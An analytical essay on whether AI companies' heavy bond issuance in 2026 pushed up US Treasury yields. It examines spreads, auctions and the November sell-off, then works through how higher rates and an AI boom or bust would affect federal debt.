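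| Main cause | Spreads on AI bonds | Demand for Treasuries | Yields in other countries | Treasury yields if AI shares fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors prefer AI bonds to Treasuries | stay narrow | buyers move to company bonds | rise less than in the US | fall if AI companies borrow less |
| AI companies sell too much long-term risk | may widen | weakest for long bonds | rise less, unless the effect spreads | fall if AI companies borrow less |
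| Government debt | narrow, if Treasuries seem less safe | weak, especially for long bonds | rise where governments owe a lot | change little |
| Fed policy, growth and oil | change little | no clear shift | rise in most countries | fall if investors expect slower growth |

### Spreads and the cost of default insurance

Yardeni's observation that Treasury yields had moved while spreads had not is roughly right for the corporate bond market as a whole. By early November, investment-grade dollar bonds had returned only 0.1% more than Treasuries in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), which summarises research by the Goldman Sachs credit strategist Amanda Lynam. An unchanged spread of 80 basis points would earn about 0.7% in ten months. Falling prices offset most of that, which implies that the average spread widened by about 10 basis points, assuming a duration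 of six or seven years. The 10-year Treasury yield rose by almost 80 basis points over the same period.

But a narrow spread can also be a sign that the government's credit is getting worse. Investors have long accepted a lower yield on Treasuries because they are safe and easy to sell. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt*, a paper for the Aspen Institute, that this safety premium has eroded. If investors used to give up 30 basis points for safety and now give up only 10, Treasury yields rise by 20 basis points relative to company bonds, and spreads narrow even though no company has become safer. Narrow spreads therefore fit both Yardeni's argument and the view that government debt is to blame.

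MSCI looked only at the five hyperscalers and found that spreads on many of their bonds had gradually risen towards ordinary investment-grade levels since borrowing accelerated in the autumn of 2025. MSCI and Yardeni seem to disagree because they measured different things. Yardeni compared AI companies' borrowing costs with Treasury yields in the summer of 2026, while MSCI spent about a year tracking the spreads between five-year hyperscaler bonds and swap rates.

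The choice of benchmark could account for some of the difference. Suppose the five-year Treasury yields 4.4%, the five-year swap rate is 4.1% and a hyperscaler's bond yields 4.8%. The bond's spread is 40 basis points over the Treasury and 70 over the swap rate. If the Treasury and bond yields both rise by 10 basis points while the swap rate doesn't change, the spread over the Treasury, which Yardeni uses, stays at 40, but the spread over the swap rate, which MSCI uses, widens to 80.

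MSCI also found that the cost of credit default swaps (CDS) on most hyperscalers had risen even more than their bond spreads. A CDS is insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee and receives compensation if the borrower defaults. At 64 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $64,000 a year.

The price of CDS can rise even when investors don't think default is more likely. Banks limit how much they can lose on any one borrower, and a bank that wants to do more business with Meta can buy CDS protection to stay within its limit. As Meta borrows more, banks need more protection, which can push up the price even while Meta's finances stay strong. MSCI thought banks might be getting close to the limit of the hyperscaler business they could support, which would slow future borrowing. Borrowing showed little sign of slowing by early November, when the five hyperscalers sold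 $67 billion of bonds in about a week.

AI bonds became much less like Treasuries during the autumn. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that by 22 September buyers were cautious about bonds from AI-related companies but were bidding eagerly for those of banks and industrial firms. In mid-October, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) described a surge in borrowing costs at CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reported record prices for insurance against defaults by US technology companies.

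Late in October, the average spread on investment-grade corporate bonds worldwide reached 129 basis points, the widest since May 2025. 杨, in *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场*, blamed AI borrowing, higher oil prices and political turmoil in France. Meta had just disclosed that it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years and wanted to do so before competitors used up the available financing. The average US spread was still only 87 basis points, below its ten-year average of about 109.

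The averages hide large differences between borrowers. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) gives the results of a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033:

| Borrower | Median widening of spreads over three months to early December |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 basis points |
| All five hyperscalers | 18 basis points |
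| Chip makers | 30 basis points |
| Data-centre projects | 118 basis points |
| Oracle | 178 basis points |

By then, few investors would have treated Oracle's bonds as a substitute for Treasuries, though Microsoft's are still a plausible one. But AI companies were also having to offer more extra yield on new bonds. Companies usually offer slightly more yield on a new bond than on their existing ones, and this premium averaged about 18 basis points on AI deals in early November, compared with about 8 since the start of 2025 and less than 7 on other companies' deals, according to 华尔街见闻.

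The timing counts against Yardeni's August argument. If Treasury yields had risen because investors preferred AI bonds, the rise should have stopped or slowed once investors became wary of those bonds. But the 10-year yield made most of its climb above 5% in the second half of September, when buyers were already picky about AI bonds. Investors' preference for AI bonds may have raised yields somewhat in the summer, but it doesn't explain the September rise well.

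The argument about interest-rate risk still holds when spreads widen. Index funds also link the two markets in a way that does not depend much on spreads. A fund that tracks the whole US bond market holds Treasuries and company bonds roughly in proportion to the amounts outstanding. If Treasuries make up $60 of every $100 in the index and companies sell another $5 of bonds, Treasuries fall to $60 of $105, or 57%. A fund with no new money then has to sell some of its Treasuries to buy the company bonds. MSCI expects AI debt to have an especially strong effect through investors of this kind. The Treasury is also selling a lot of new debt, which offsets the fall in its share.

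### Who is buying?

Yardeni Research's figures on foreign investors are the most direct evidence that investors are moving from Treasuries to corporate bonds. According to Axios, private investors abroad bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds over 12 months, compared with $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds.

These private foreign investors were still adding to their Treasury holdings. The figures cover all US companies and give no comparison with earlier years. They don't show that these investors would have bought more Treasuries if AI companies had borrowed less.

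The gap between the two totals is also small, at $61 billion, or about 3% of the federal deficit. If foreigners had spent all of that on Treasuries instead, research on the Fed's bond purchases implies that the 10-year yield would have been about one basis point lower. The shift could be larger, since some of the other $329 billion of corporate purchases might also have gone to Treasuries in earlier years, but that would need evidence.

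Treasury auctions give a more frequent measure of demand. The Treasury offers a fixed amount of notes, and investors bid by naming the yield they want. The Treasury accepts the lowest yields first and stops when it has sold all the notes. All successful bidders then receive the highest yield it accepted. If demand is weak, the Treasury has to accept higher yields to sell the full amount.

The five-year note is convenient for comparison because the Treasury sold $70 billion of it at each of these auctions:

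| Five-year note auction | Yield | Bids per dollar sold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 3.710% | 2.34 | U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2025) |
| 24 June 2026 | 4.200% | 2.35 | U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026) |
| 26 August 2026 | 4.393% | 2.37 | *Bond Market Update* (2026) |

The number of bids hardly changed while the yield rose by 68 basis points. Demand was also about average in late October, according to dpa-AFX's *Five-Year Note Auction Attracts Average Demand* (2026), after the 10-year yield had risen above 5% and fallen back.

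Indirect bidders, who bid through a dealer and include many foreign central banks and fund managers, took 61.5% of the notes at August's auction, according to *Bond Market Update*, from the research firm Briefing.com. Their average at the previous 12 auctions was 63.7%, a difference of about $1.5 billion on a $70 billion sale. Direct bidders, mostly large domestic investors, took 28.4%, up from an average of 24.8%. Dealers, who have to bid at every auction and end up with what others don't buy, took the remaining 10% or so, slightly less than their average of 11.5%.

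The Treasury paid 4.393% that day, only 0.2 basis points above the 4.391% at which the notes had been trading just before the auction. A large gap would have meant that the Treasury had to offer a discount to sell everything.

Demand may still have been weak in a broader sense, because investors may have bid as usual only after yields had risen enough to attract them. Five-year notes are also a poor test of the effect of AI borrowing. Their yields depend heavily on expectations about the Fed, and technology and AI companies are most prominent among sellers of bonds longer than ten years. Auctions of 20- and 30-year Treasuries would be a better test, particularly in weeks when hyperscalers were also selling large amounts of long-term debt.

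If an auction of 30-year Treasury bonds went badly, what investors bought instead might show whether the deficit or AI borrowing was responsible, which the auction result alone would not. An investor worried about US government debt has no particular reason to choose a 30-year Amazon bond over, say, gold or German government bonds.

### Yields in other countries

In *Forget AI, debt has become the main character on Wall Street*, Ma (2026) linked August's rise in British, French, German and Japanese yields to oil prices and governments' continued large deficits after the pandemic. Analysts at Capital Economics, a research firm, thought investors everywhere wanted more compensation for fiscal, geopolitical and policy uncertainty. They also said recent events did not justify the speed of the sell-off.

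AI companies have borrowed far too little in these countries' currencies to explain such a widespread rise. If AI borrowing did raise yields in Japan or Germany, most of the effect must have come from the US.

Tony Rodriguez, head of fixed income strategy at the fund manager Nuveen, told Axios that greater demand for capital was "pushing up rates for everybody globally".

Canada, where the 10-year yield rose by 60 basis points while the US yield rose by 80, can help to show how much depends on this. Call the part due to global causes G and the part due to American causes A, and suppose that a share s of the American part spreads to Canada:

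US: G + A = 80

Canada: G + sA = 60

Subtracting the second line from the first gives A = 20/(1 − s). If none of the American effect spreads to Canada, American causes account for 20 basis points of the US rise and global causes for the other 60. If half of it spreads, American and global causes account for 40 each. If three-quarters spreads, American causes account for the entire rise in both countries.

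The calculation assumes that oil and other global causes affected the two countries equally, which is unlikely to be exactly right. A also includes the effects of the US deficit and the strength of the US economy, so AI borrowing can account for only part of it. The comparison still shows that rising yields abroad could reflect either a common cause or US influence on other countries, so they don't settle the argument.

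How easily a rise in US yields spreads to other countries depends on what caused it. A Japanese insurer that buys Treasuries often hedges against a fall in the dollar, at a cost roughly equal to the gap between US and Japanese short-term interest rates. If US 10-year yields rise by half a percentage point because the Fed has raised its rate by the same amount, the hedge costs half a point more and the insurer gains nothing by moving money to the US. If yields rise because the term premium has gone up, the hedge costs the same and Treasuries become more attractive, so Japanese bonds have to yield more to keep the insurer's money.

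The effects of a glut of long-term American bonds, whether from AI companies or the government, would therefore spread abroad fairly easily. But most of the models attribute only about a quarter of the rise in the US yield to the term premium. Oil, which raised inflation in all of these countries at once, is a simpler explanation for most of the shared rise in yields. Heavy government debts may also have contributed.

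### The sell-off of November 2026

The main index of US chip shares fell by 12.25% on Thursday 5 November, its worst day since March 2020, according to Rastogi's *Dead Load* (2026). The S&P 500 fell by 4.4%. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in that week's midterm elections, and many of the winning candidates had promised to restrict data centres. Investors also had doubts about what AI companies were worth. *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that market coverage did not establish the election as the only cause.

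Investors who sold shares put some of the money into Treasuries, and yields dipped. The 10-year yield was above 5% again by the middle of the month. It fell again in late November but was back above 5% in early December.

Spreads on AI bonds had been widening since October as technology shares fell, and weaker borrowers found it harder to raise money. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, says banks tightened their terms even for some projects with a hyperscaler's guarantee, and smaller cloud companies shelved bond sales.

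Yet November was the second-busiest month of the year for AI borrowing. Some of the largest deals came just before the sell-off. Between 29 October and the election results, the five hyperscalers completed five deals worth $67 billion, including Microsoft's first dollar bond since 2017. Goldman's analysts thought the companies were partly raising money early for 2027 in case investors became less willing to lend.

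Robin Brooks saw the sell-off as a "natural experiment" that could separate the effects of AI and government debt. Brooks concluded that long-term yields were up "because of mounting fiscal stress, not because of AI" (Ma, 2026, *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*).

His main evidence is the 10-year yield that the market implies for ten years from now, known as the 10y10y forward yield. Buying a 20-year bond should earn about the same as buying a 10-year bond and then reinvesting in another one. The forward yield f is the return on the second bond that makes the two equal:

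(1 + 20-year yield)²⁰ = (1 + 10-year yield)¹⁰ × (1 + f)¹⁰

If the 10-year yield is 4.9% and the 20-year yield is 5.3%, f is 5.7%. The current business cycle should have little influence on interest rates that far ahead, so Brooks uses f to measure the compensation investors want for long-term risks such as growing government debt.

The two-year and 10-year yields fell in the sell-off, but the forward yield did not. In the example, the forward yield would not fall if the 10-year yield fell by 0.10 percentage points and the 20-year yield by only 0.05. Brooks argued that if the AI boom had been holding up long-term yields, the forward yield should have fallen too.

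That would follow if the fall in share prices had sharply reduced AI companies' borrowing. But lower share prices do not cancel bonds that investors already hold, and the companies had already made many of their spending commitments. Rastogi calculates that the four biggest AI spenders have about $3.1 trillion in long-term debt, purchase commitments and leases that have not yet started, up from $400 billion in 2023. The companies have to pay most of this whatever happens to their share prices.

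Lower share prices could make AI companies borrow more. Alphabet raised about $62 billion by selling shares in the first nine months of 2026, and Meta was selling up to $97.5 billion. If Meta's share price falls by 10%, the same number of shares raises 10% less money, so Meta has to sell more shares, borrow the difference or spend less. Amazon spent $77 billion on capital projects in the September quarter, but its operations brought in only $42 billion, so it could not easily do without outside money.

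Goldman expected the hyperscalers to sell $440 billion of bonds in 2027, with data-centre projects adding about $300 billion. If the sell-off had persuaded investors that the total would be a fifth smaller, the reduction would be about 0.5% of GDP. According to the research on Fed purchases, that would lower the 10-year yield by two or three basis points, or perhaps five after allowing for the long maturities of AI bonds. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in a week when investors were also rushing to buy safe assets.

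The stable forward yield is evidence against the stronger claim that the AI boom had greatly raised investors' long-run interest-rate forecasts, because a 12% fall in chip shares should have led some of them to reconsider. Whether the result supports the fiscal explanation is less clear. The elections changed control of Congress, which sets taxes and spending, so investors may have revised their views of the deficit and of AI in the same week, and the two effects would then be hard to separate.

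Brooks also cited the jobs report that followed. Employers had added more than twice as many jobs as forecasters expected, and the two-year yield rose more than it had after similar surprises. He took this as evidence that US growth does not depend on AI and that AI was not responsible for high yields. But the two-year yield mostly reflects what investors expect from the Fed, so its reaction to a jobs report provides little evidence about whether Amazon's 30-year bonds or the deficit is raising the term premium.

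The evidence is also too imprecise to show that AI borrowing has no effect on Treasury yields. The hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds around the start of November, equal to about 0.2% of GDP and enough to raise the 10-year yield by perhaps one or two basis points. The yield barely changed between 22 October and the end of October, as the first of these deals began, but ordinary daily movements would have hidden an effect that small.

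Studying many events should give a more reliable answer than studying one week. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examined whether market reactions to news about government finances and AI could explain why estimates of the neutral rate had risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Neither kind of news accounted for the increase. This weakens the claim that either AI or the deficit has clearly raised long-run interest rates. However, the result concerns short-term real rates in the long run, while a glut of bonds should mainly affect the term premium.

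## How AI spending could affect the US government's credit

The US government can pay more to borrow without becoming more likely to default. Even investors who are certain they will be repaid want a yield that covers expected short-term rates and the term premium. Default risk adds to that yield. An investor who expects a 0.5% chance of default each year, and a 20% loss if it happens, needs an extra 0.5% × 20%, or 10 basis points, to break even.

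When the 10-year yield passed 5%, Maya MacGuineas called a fiscal crisis "a distinct possibility". She runs the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits. According to Pringle, optimists replied that yields may have risen because investors expected more growth or inflation, not because they thought US debt was riskier.

The US borrows in dollars, which the Federal Reserve can create, so the government never has to run out of money to pay its lenders. It could still miss a payment if Congress refused to raise the debt limit, the legal cap on federal borrowing, but AI spending has little to do with this kind of default. The European agency Scope Ratings expects federal debt to reach the $41.1 trillion limit by early 2027, after which the Treasury could keep paying for several months with emergency accounting measures (Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt is increasingly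 at the mercy of the market*). Shortly before the midterm elections, Fitch warned that a Democratic victory in either house would make a standoff over the limit more likely, the Turkish state news agency reported (Anadolu Ajansı, *Fitch*). Democrats then won both houses.

The government could also pay its debts in full, but with dollars that buy less. Brooks (2026) argued in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* that the Treasury's August buybacks had made investors fear debt monetisation, in which a central bank creates money to buy government debt. The dollar fell, and investors bought assets they considered safer. But the compensation bond investors demanded for inflation rose only slightly in August and September, and it would have risen much more if most of them had expected the government to inflate its debt away.

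### Credit ratings and default insurance

Four rating agencies reviewed the US between June and November 2026. All of them kept its rating unchanged, with a stable outlook.

| Agency | Date | Rating | Steps below the top rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 26 June | AA+ | 1 |
| Fitch | 13 August | AA+ | 1 |
| Scope | 2 October | AA- | 3 |
| Moody's | 19 November | Aa1 | 1 |

Rating agencies weigh the size of the US economy and the dollar's role in world finance against the government's poor finances. Fitch says in a statement reposted by Mark (2026) in *Fitch issues new statement and outlook on U.S. credit rating* that US debt is more than double the median for countries with AA ratings. It adds that central banks hold 58% of their reserves in dollars, which gives the US unusual freedom to borrow. Moody's rates the country's economic strength at aaa but its fiscal strength at only ba2 (Anadolu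 Ajansı, *Moody's ABD'ye yönelik periyodik incelemesini tamamladı*), which would be below investment grade as an overall rating.

An agency can give a stable outlook even when it expects the government's finances to worsen. Moody's forecasts that interest will rise from 19.5% of federal revenue to about 29% by 2036, and its rating already allows for this. It would consider a downgrade if the finances worsened much faster than it expects, or if US institutions became much weaker. Ed Parker, Fitch's head of sovereign research, told Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) in October that he was watching the deficit, the share of revenue spent on interest, and the ratio of debt to GDP. He said Fitch's rating could come under pressure if all three kept getting worse and the government had no credible plan.

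Some of the agencies' assumptions already look doubtful. In June, S&P expected "solid tariff income" to help limit the deficit, according to Reuters' *S&P affirms ‘AA+’ credit rating for US, cites economic resilience* (2026). By October, customs revenue was well below the previous year's.

Investors can also insure against a US government default by buying credit default swaps. The economist Paul Krugman used the price of these swaps in August as evidence that markets weren't necessarily worried about the government's long-run finances. Lustig (2026) replied in *What are US Treasury markets really telling us?* that this price is a poor guide to the risk of default. Few investors trade the swaps, and a US default might ruin the bank that sold the insurance. The bank would have to find, during a financial panic, about 45 cents in cash for every dollar insured. The collateral behind the swaps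 can include Treasuries. Buyers who doubt they would be paid in full will pay less for the insurance, so its price may understate the risk.

Higher yields distort the price of default insurance upward. After a default, the contract pays the difference between a bond's face value and the market price of the cheapest eligible bond. An old Treasury bond that has 25 years left and pays 1.5% a year is worth about 61 cents on the dollar when long-term yields are 4%, but only 48 cents when they are 5.3%. The payout therefore rises from 39 cents to 52, and the insurance should cost about a third more, even if nobody thinks default has become more likely.

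### The debt arithmetic

Economists usually judge a government's debt against GDP, because a larger economy can pay more tax. The ratio changes each year according to this formula:

new debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + average interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

The growth rate is the growth rate of GDP in current dollars, including inflation. The primary deficit is the deficit before interest, as a share of GDP. If the interest rate is higher than the growth rate, the ratio of debt to GDP rises unless the government runs a primary surplus. A large enough primary deficit raises the ratio even when the interest rate is lower than the growth rate.

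The US is in the second position. Ma gives the CRFB's figures for the fiscal year that ended in September: publicly held debt of 100% of GDP, a deficit of 6.2% and interest of 3.4%. That leaves a primary deficit of 2.8% and implies an average interest rate of about 3.4%. Suppose GDP grows by 4% a year, half of it from inflation. After one year the ratio is:

100 × 1.034/1.04 + 2.8 = 102.2

If the average interest rate is one percentage point higher, the ratio is:

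100 × 1.044/1.04 + 2.8 = 103.2

One extra point of debt is small in a single year, but it recurs every year, and the government pays interest on it. After ten years, the debt reaches 122% of GDP at the lower rate and 132% at the higher rate. To hold the ratio at 100%, the government would have to cut its primary deficit to 0.6% of GDP at the lower rate, or run a primary surplus of 0.4% at the higher rate.

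### Why the cost arrives slowly

This example applies the higher rate to all the debt at once, but in practice the government keeps paying the old rate on each note until it matures. An extra percentage point on the whole $32.3 trillion would therefore cost the full $323 billion a year only after the Treasury had refinanced all of it.

*Surging Treasury yields expose a brutal truth* (Tully, 2026) reported in late May that the Treasury would have to borrow almost $10 trillion over the next 12 months, about $7.5 trillion to repay maturing debt and $2 trillion to cover the deficit. If it paid one percentage point more on that $9.5 trillion, its annual interest bill would be $95 billion higher by the end of those 12 months. The extra interest paid during the period would be about half that, because the Treasury would borrow the money gradually.

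How quickly the government's interest costs rise also depends on why yields have risen. When the Fed raises its policy rate, the Treasury soon pays more on its short-term bills. AI companies' bonds would be expected mainly to raise the term premium. A higher term premium mostly affects newly sold notes and bonds, which make up a smaller part of each year's borrowing than bills do.

The government's interest bill will keep growing for years even if yields stop rising. The average rate on the Treasury's existing notes and bonds was 3.23% in May. When $100 billion of that debt matures and the Treasury replaces it at 5%, the annual interest rises from $3.2 billion to $5 billion. Net interest rose by $81 billion in fiscal 2026 to a record $1.05 trillion. Fitch found that the median 10-year yield across ten rich countries was 161 basis points above the average rate on existing debt, according to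 华尔街见闻, and the US gap was about as wide.

Parker points out that this delay gives governments time to adjust. The US may have less time than some others, because the Treasury has been relying more on short-term debt, which it has to refinance sooner.

The CRFB estimates that yields about one percentage point above the Congressional Budget Office's forecast would add $3.5 trillion to the debt over ten years. That is about 7% of GDP in 2036 if GDP grows by 4% a year. The simple example gave nearly 11%, partly because it left out the gradual refinancing of the debt. The CBO expected the 10-year yield to be 4.3% from 2028 to 2031 and 4.4% in the five years after that. The yield on 2 October was 5.27%, nearly as high as in the CRFB's scenario.

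### What AI companies' bonds could cost the government

AI companies' bonds probably account for a small part of this extra interest. If they add 4 to 20 basis points to Treasury yields and the effect lasts for a decade, the CRFB's estimate implies $140 billion to $700 billion of extra debt. This range is probably too high, since the CRFB's scenario appears to cover a broad rise in yields, and AI companies' bonds should mainly affect long-term yields.

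In *What Are Bond Markets Telling Us?*, Krugman (2026) accepted that higher rates make future deficits worse but advised policymakers not to panic. At this scale, the feedback from extra interest to extra borrowing is weak. An extra $700 billion of debt would be about 1.5% of GDP in 2036. By the CBO's rule of thumb, it would raise yields by another 3 basis points, and the additional interest from that increase would be smaller still.

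AI investment as a whole could have a larger effect than the bonds. Brian Coulton, Fitch's chief economist, told 华尔街见闻 that investment demand was rising faster than saving, which put upward pressure on real interest rates worldwide. But the government may collect more tax if the investment makes the economy grow faster.

### The bet on AI growth

In August 2026, The Economist argued that governments increasingly appear to be betting on economic growth to pay their bills, and that this now means betting on AI. Hindustan Times carried the argument on 6 August in *Governments are making a dangerous bet on the AI boom* (2026). Governments can make this bet without announcing it, by continuing to run large deficits. The description fits the US fairly well, since Moody's expects deficits to stay above 6% of GDP for the next ten years unless policy changes considerably, and Treasury Secretary Bessent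 has predicted a productivity boom.

With an average interest rate of 3.4% and no reduction in the primary deficit, GDP would have to grow by 6.4% a year, instead of 4%, to keep the debt at 100% of GDP. The rating agencies are not forecasting growth close to that. Moody's says AI spending is supporting growth now and could raise productivity later, but considers the size of the gains uncertain. It expects the economy to grow by 2% a year after inflation in 2027 and 2028.

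In *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (2026), Dean Baker, an economist who thinks people worry too much about the debt, estimates how an AI boom might affect GDP. He assumes productivity would grow 2.5% a year, faster than the CBO's forecast of 1.5% but slower than the 3% of 1995–2005. GDP in 2036 would then be $42.8 trillion in 2026 dollars, $4 trillion more than the CBO projects.

Baker compares this gain with the cost of large deficits. If the government borrows $2 trillion a year for a decade instead of $1 trillion, it will owe $10 trillion more and pay $350 billion to $400 billion more in interest in 2036. He considers this a small cost for a country with an extra $4 trillion of income.

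The government can pay interest only out of the part of that income it collects in tax, however, so the comparison makes the public finances look stronger than they are. Moody's figures imply that federal revenue is about 17% of GDP, and 17% of $4 trillion is $680 billion. This extra revenue would still cover the extra interest if the new income were taxed like existing income and Congress did not spend the revenue on something else. If most of the gains went to company profits instead of wages, the Treasury might collect less.

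Faster growth also tends to raise interest rates, because companies want to invest more and households that expect higher incomes have less reason to save. In a common textbook model of saving, the real interest rate rises by one percentage point for each extra point of growth in income per person. The table extends the earlier example to show the size of this effect. In the third column, the primary deficit stays at 2.8% of GDP, which means government spending grows with the economy. In the last column, the government saves all the revenue from the extra growth.

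| Growth rate | Average interest rate | Debt after ten years, spending grows with GDP | Debt after ten years, extra revenue saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.4% | 122% of GDP | – |
| 5% | 3.4% | 112% | 102% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 117% | 107% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 122% | 112% |
| 4% | 4.4% | 132% | – |

If interest rates rise as much as growth, the boom lowers the debt ratio only if Congress saves some of the extra revenue. Even in the most favourable case, debt ends the decade slightly above where it began. The interest rates in the first three rows are also optimistic, because refinancing is already pushing the average rate above 3.4%.

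Rates might rise by less than the textbook model implies. PIMCO found in a July essay that long-term real rates had fallen on days when AI companies released important models. The government would also benefit from refinancing its debt slowly, since a boom would raise tax revenue immediately while much of the old debt kept its low rates.

In 2026, interest rates rose before any large gain in productivity. According to Bove (2026), in *Before AI gains materialize*, Moody's had warned in February that the windfall from AI might be years away, while governments had to deal with the spending and debt now. Meanwhile, the Treasury is refinancing trillions of dollars of debt.

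### If AI spending collapses

Baker also considers a slump. He estimates that AI investment is about 1.6% of GDP, assuming that AI accounts for 80% of the increase since 2023 in spending on computing equipment and software. He thinks this investment could fall to almost nothing in a crash. If share prices fell by 20–30%, Americans would lose $16 trillion to $24 trillion of wealth. If they spent roughly three cents less for each dollar lost, consumption would drop by 1.5–2.2% of GDP, on top of the fall in investment.

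Together, these losses would reduce demand by 3–4% of GDP and might raise unemployment by two or three percentage points. Baker probably overstates the direct effect on US output. Much of the equipment in American data centres is imported, so foreign suppliers would bear some of the loss.

If GDP fell short by 3–4%, and tax revenue fell in proportion, the government would lose about $160 billion to $215 billion a year. It would also collect less capital gains tax and pay more unemployment benefits. Weaker GDP would also raise the debt ratio directly. In a year when GDP in current dollars didn't grow, debt would rise from 100% to about 106% of GDP, instead of 102%, even before the deficit widened.

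The government might also face demands to rescue lenders. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" and start a long investment bust, according to Fortune (2026).

However, Baker expects interest rates to fall sharply as the Fed tries to support the economy, and investors leaving shares might also buy Treasuries. The Treasury's reliance on short-term borrowing would then help it, because it could refinance sooner at lower rates. Based on the refinancing figures given in May, each percentage point off its borrowing costs would save about $95 billion a year after 12 months. A two-point fall would roughly make up for the taxes lost in Baker's slump, but would not also cover the cost of benefits or rescues. The savings would grow as more debt matured.

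Interest rates would probably fall in a severe recession, but this isn't certain. The Fed would find it harder to cut rates if expensive oil were still keeping inflation high. Lustig thinks investors no longer pay extra for the safety of Treasuries. If he is right, they may not rush to buy them in a crisis as they used to. The sell-off of November 2026, when yields dipped only briefly, is limited evidence for this because there was no recession.

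Baker concludes that the debt isn't worth worrying about because a crash would bring low interest rates and more urgent problems, while a boom would make the debt affordable. He believes these are the only possibilities, but AI investment could also stay high enough to keep interest rates up while raising productivity only slightly. The last row of the table shows this case, with debt reaching 132% of GDP. Baker could answer that disappointed investors would eventually stop paying for data centres, and rates would then fall. That might take years, and the government would still pay 5% until 2036 on the 10-year notes it sold in 2026.

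## Is a 10-year yield of 5% a danger line?

In late September 2026, after the 10-year yield had already passed 5%, the Indian broadcaster NDTV published an opinion column that called that level a danger line. Other commentators had given similar warnings earlier in the month, while the yield was still about 4.8%, so their predictions are easier to compare with what happened.

Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, warned that a move above 5% could make share prices fall sharply worldwide, as सिंह (2026) reported in Business Standard's Hindi edition. A week later, Hindustan Times' *What happens if the US 10-year Treasury yield hits 5%?* (2026) was more cautious, saying that if yields stayed high, higher borrowing costs, government debt and expensive shares could put pressure on the stock market.

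### Sharma's case

Sharma made a more detailed case in the Financial Times. He thought the AI bubble could burst if the 10-year yield moved "decisively" above 5%, though he didn't say how far above it would have to go or how long it would have to stay there.

Sharma estimates that AI brings in about $200 billion of revenue a year, while companies spend more than $1 trillion on data centres and other infrastructure. They increasingly fill the gap by selling bonds and new shares. He argues that a yield above 5% makes both harder to sell, because investors could earn more than 2.5% a year after expected inflation by lending to the government. He expects this to push many technology companies out of the bond market.

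The gap overstates how much these companies depend on lenders, because Amazon and Microsoft can also pay for data centres with money from their other businesses. It more accurately describes companies that do little besides AI.

Sharma also says that over 300 years, every major bubble, including the railway bubbles of the 19th century, burst only after companies' borrowing costs had risen sharply. In the past century, central banks set off the collapse by raising short-term rates. If he is right, a sharp rise in borrowing costs is dangerous, but nothing in this history makes 5% the threshold. The technology bubble of the late 1990s grew for years while the 10-year yield was mostly above that level.

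His warning about speed fits this history better. He wrote that if the yield passed 5% by November, it would have risen by more than 75 basis points in six months, and that jumps of that size had ended bull markets before. The yield rose even faster, from 4.49% in late June (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech’s $750 Billion AI Debt Binge Means Investors Now Have to*) to 5.30% on 30 September.

Sharma gives three reasons for choosing 5%. One, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of the column, is that 5% marks the top of the yield's range since the dot-com era. Many companies and investors have never had to plan for anything higher. But the top of the range was about 5.3%, which the yield reached in 2007 and again at the end of September 2026.

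### Treasuries against shares

His second reason is that a 5% Treasury yield would exceed the earnings yield on US shares, which is annual profit per share divided by share price. A share that costs $100 and earns $5 has an earnings yield of 5%, which means it trades at 20 times earnings.

Sharma's comparison therefore holds if US shares on average cost more than 20 times earnings. The dividing line moves with the Treasury yield:

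| 10-year Treasury yield | Shares earn less than the Treasury pays if they cost more than |
|---|---|
| 4.8% (early September) | 20.8 times earnings |
| 5.0% | 20.0 times earnings |
| 5.06% (early December) | 19.8 times earnings |
| 5.31% (5 October) | 18.8 times earnings |

When Treasuries pay more than shares earn, investors have less reason to accept the risk of owning shares. Sharma says this has held shares back in the past.

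But the two yields measure different things. A 10-year note bought for $100 at a 5% yield pays $5 a year until it matures. If the company's profits grow by 4% a year, the $5 it earns now becomes $7.40 after ten years. Part of that growth usually comes from inflation, so it is fairer to compare the earnings yield with the real yield on Treasuries, which was 2.93% on 30 September, about two percentage points below an earnings yield of 5%. The gap had narrowed by half a point since early August, which is bad for shares, but the ordinary yield passing 5% has no special effect on it.

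Albert Edwards of the French bank Société Générale compared Treasury yields with dividends instead of profits. He found that the 30-year yield was higher relative to the dividend yield on shares than at any time since the dot-com bust of 2000, according to Brettell, Mikolajczak and colleagues. This comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of Treasuries, since many American companies now return much of their cash to shareholders by buying back shares. 凤凰网's *美债收益率逼近5% 高估值科技股面临压力* (2026) concluded from the same figures that high valuations do not necessarily cause a bear market but do leave shares more vulnerable to bad news.

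### Interest and growth

Sharma's third reason was that if the 10-year yield stayed above 5%, the interest rate on US debt would soon exceed the expected growth rate of GDP in current dollars. The debt would then grow faster than the economy even if government revenue covered all spending except interest.

The government still pays an average of only about 3.4%, however. Suppose GDP grows by 4% a year and the Treasury gradually replaces old debt with new debt at 5%. The average rate reaches 4% once the new debt makes up 37.5% of the total:

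3.4% × 0.625 + 5% × 0.375 = 4%

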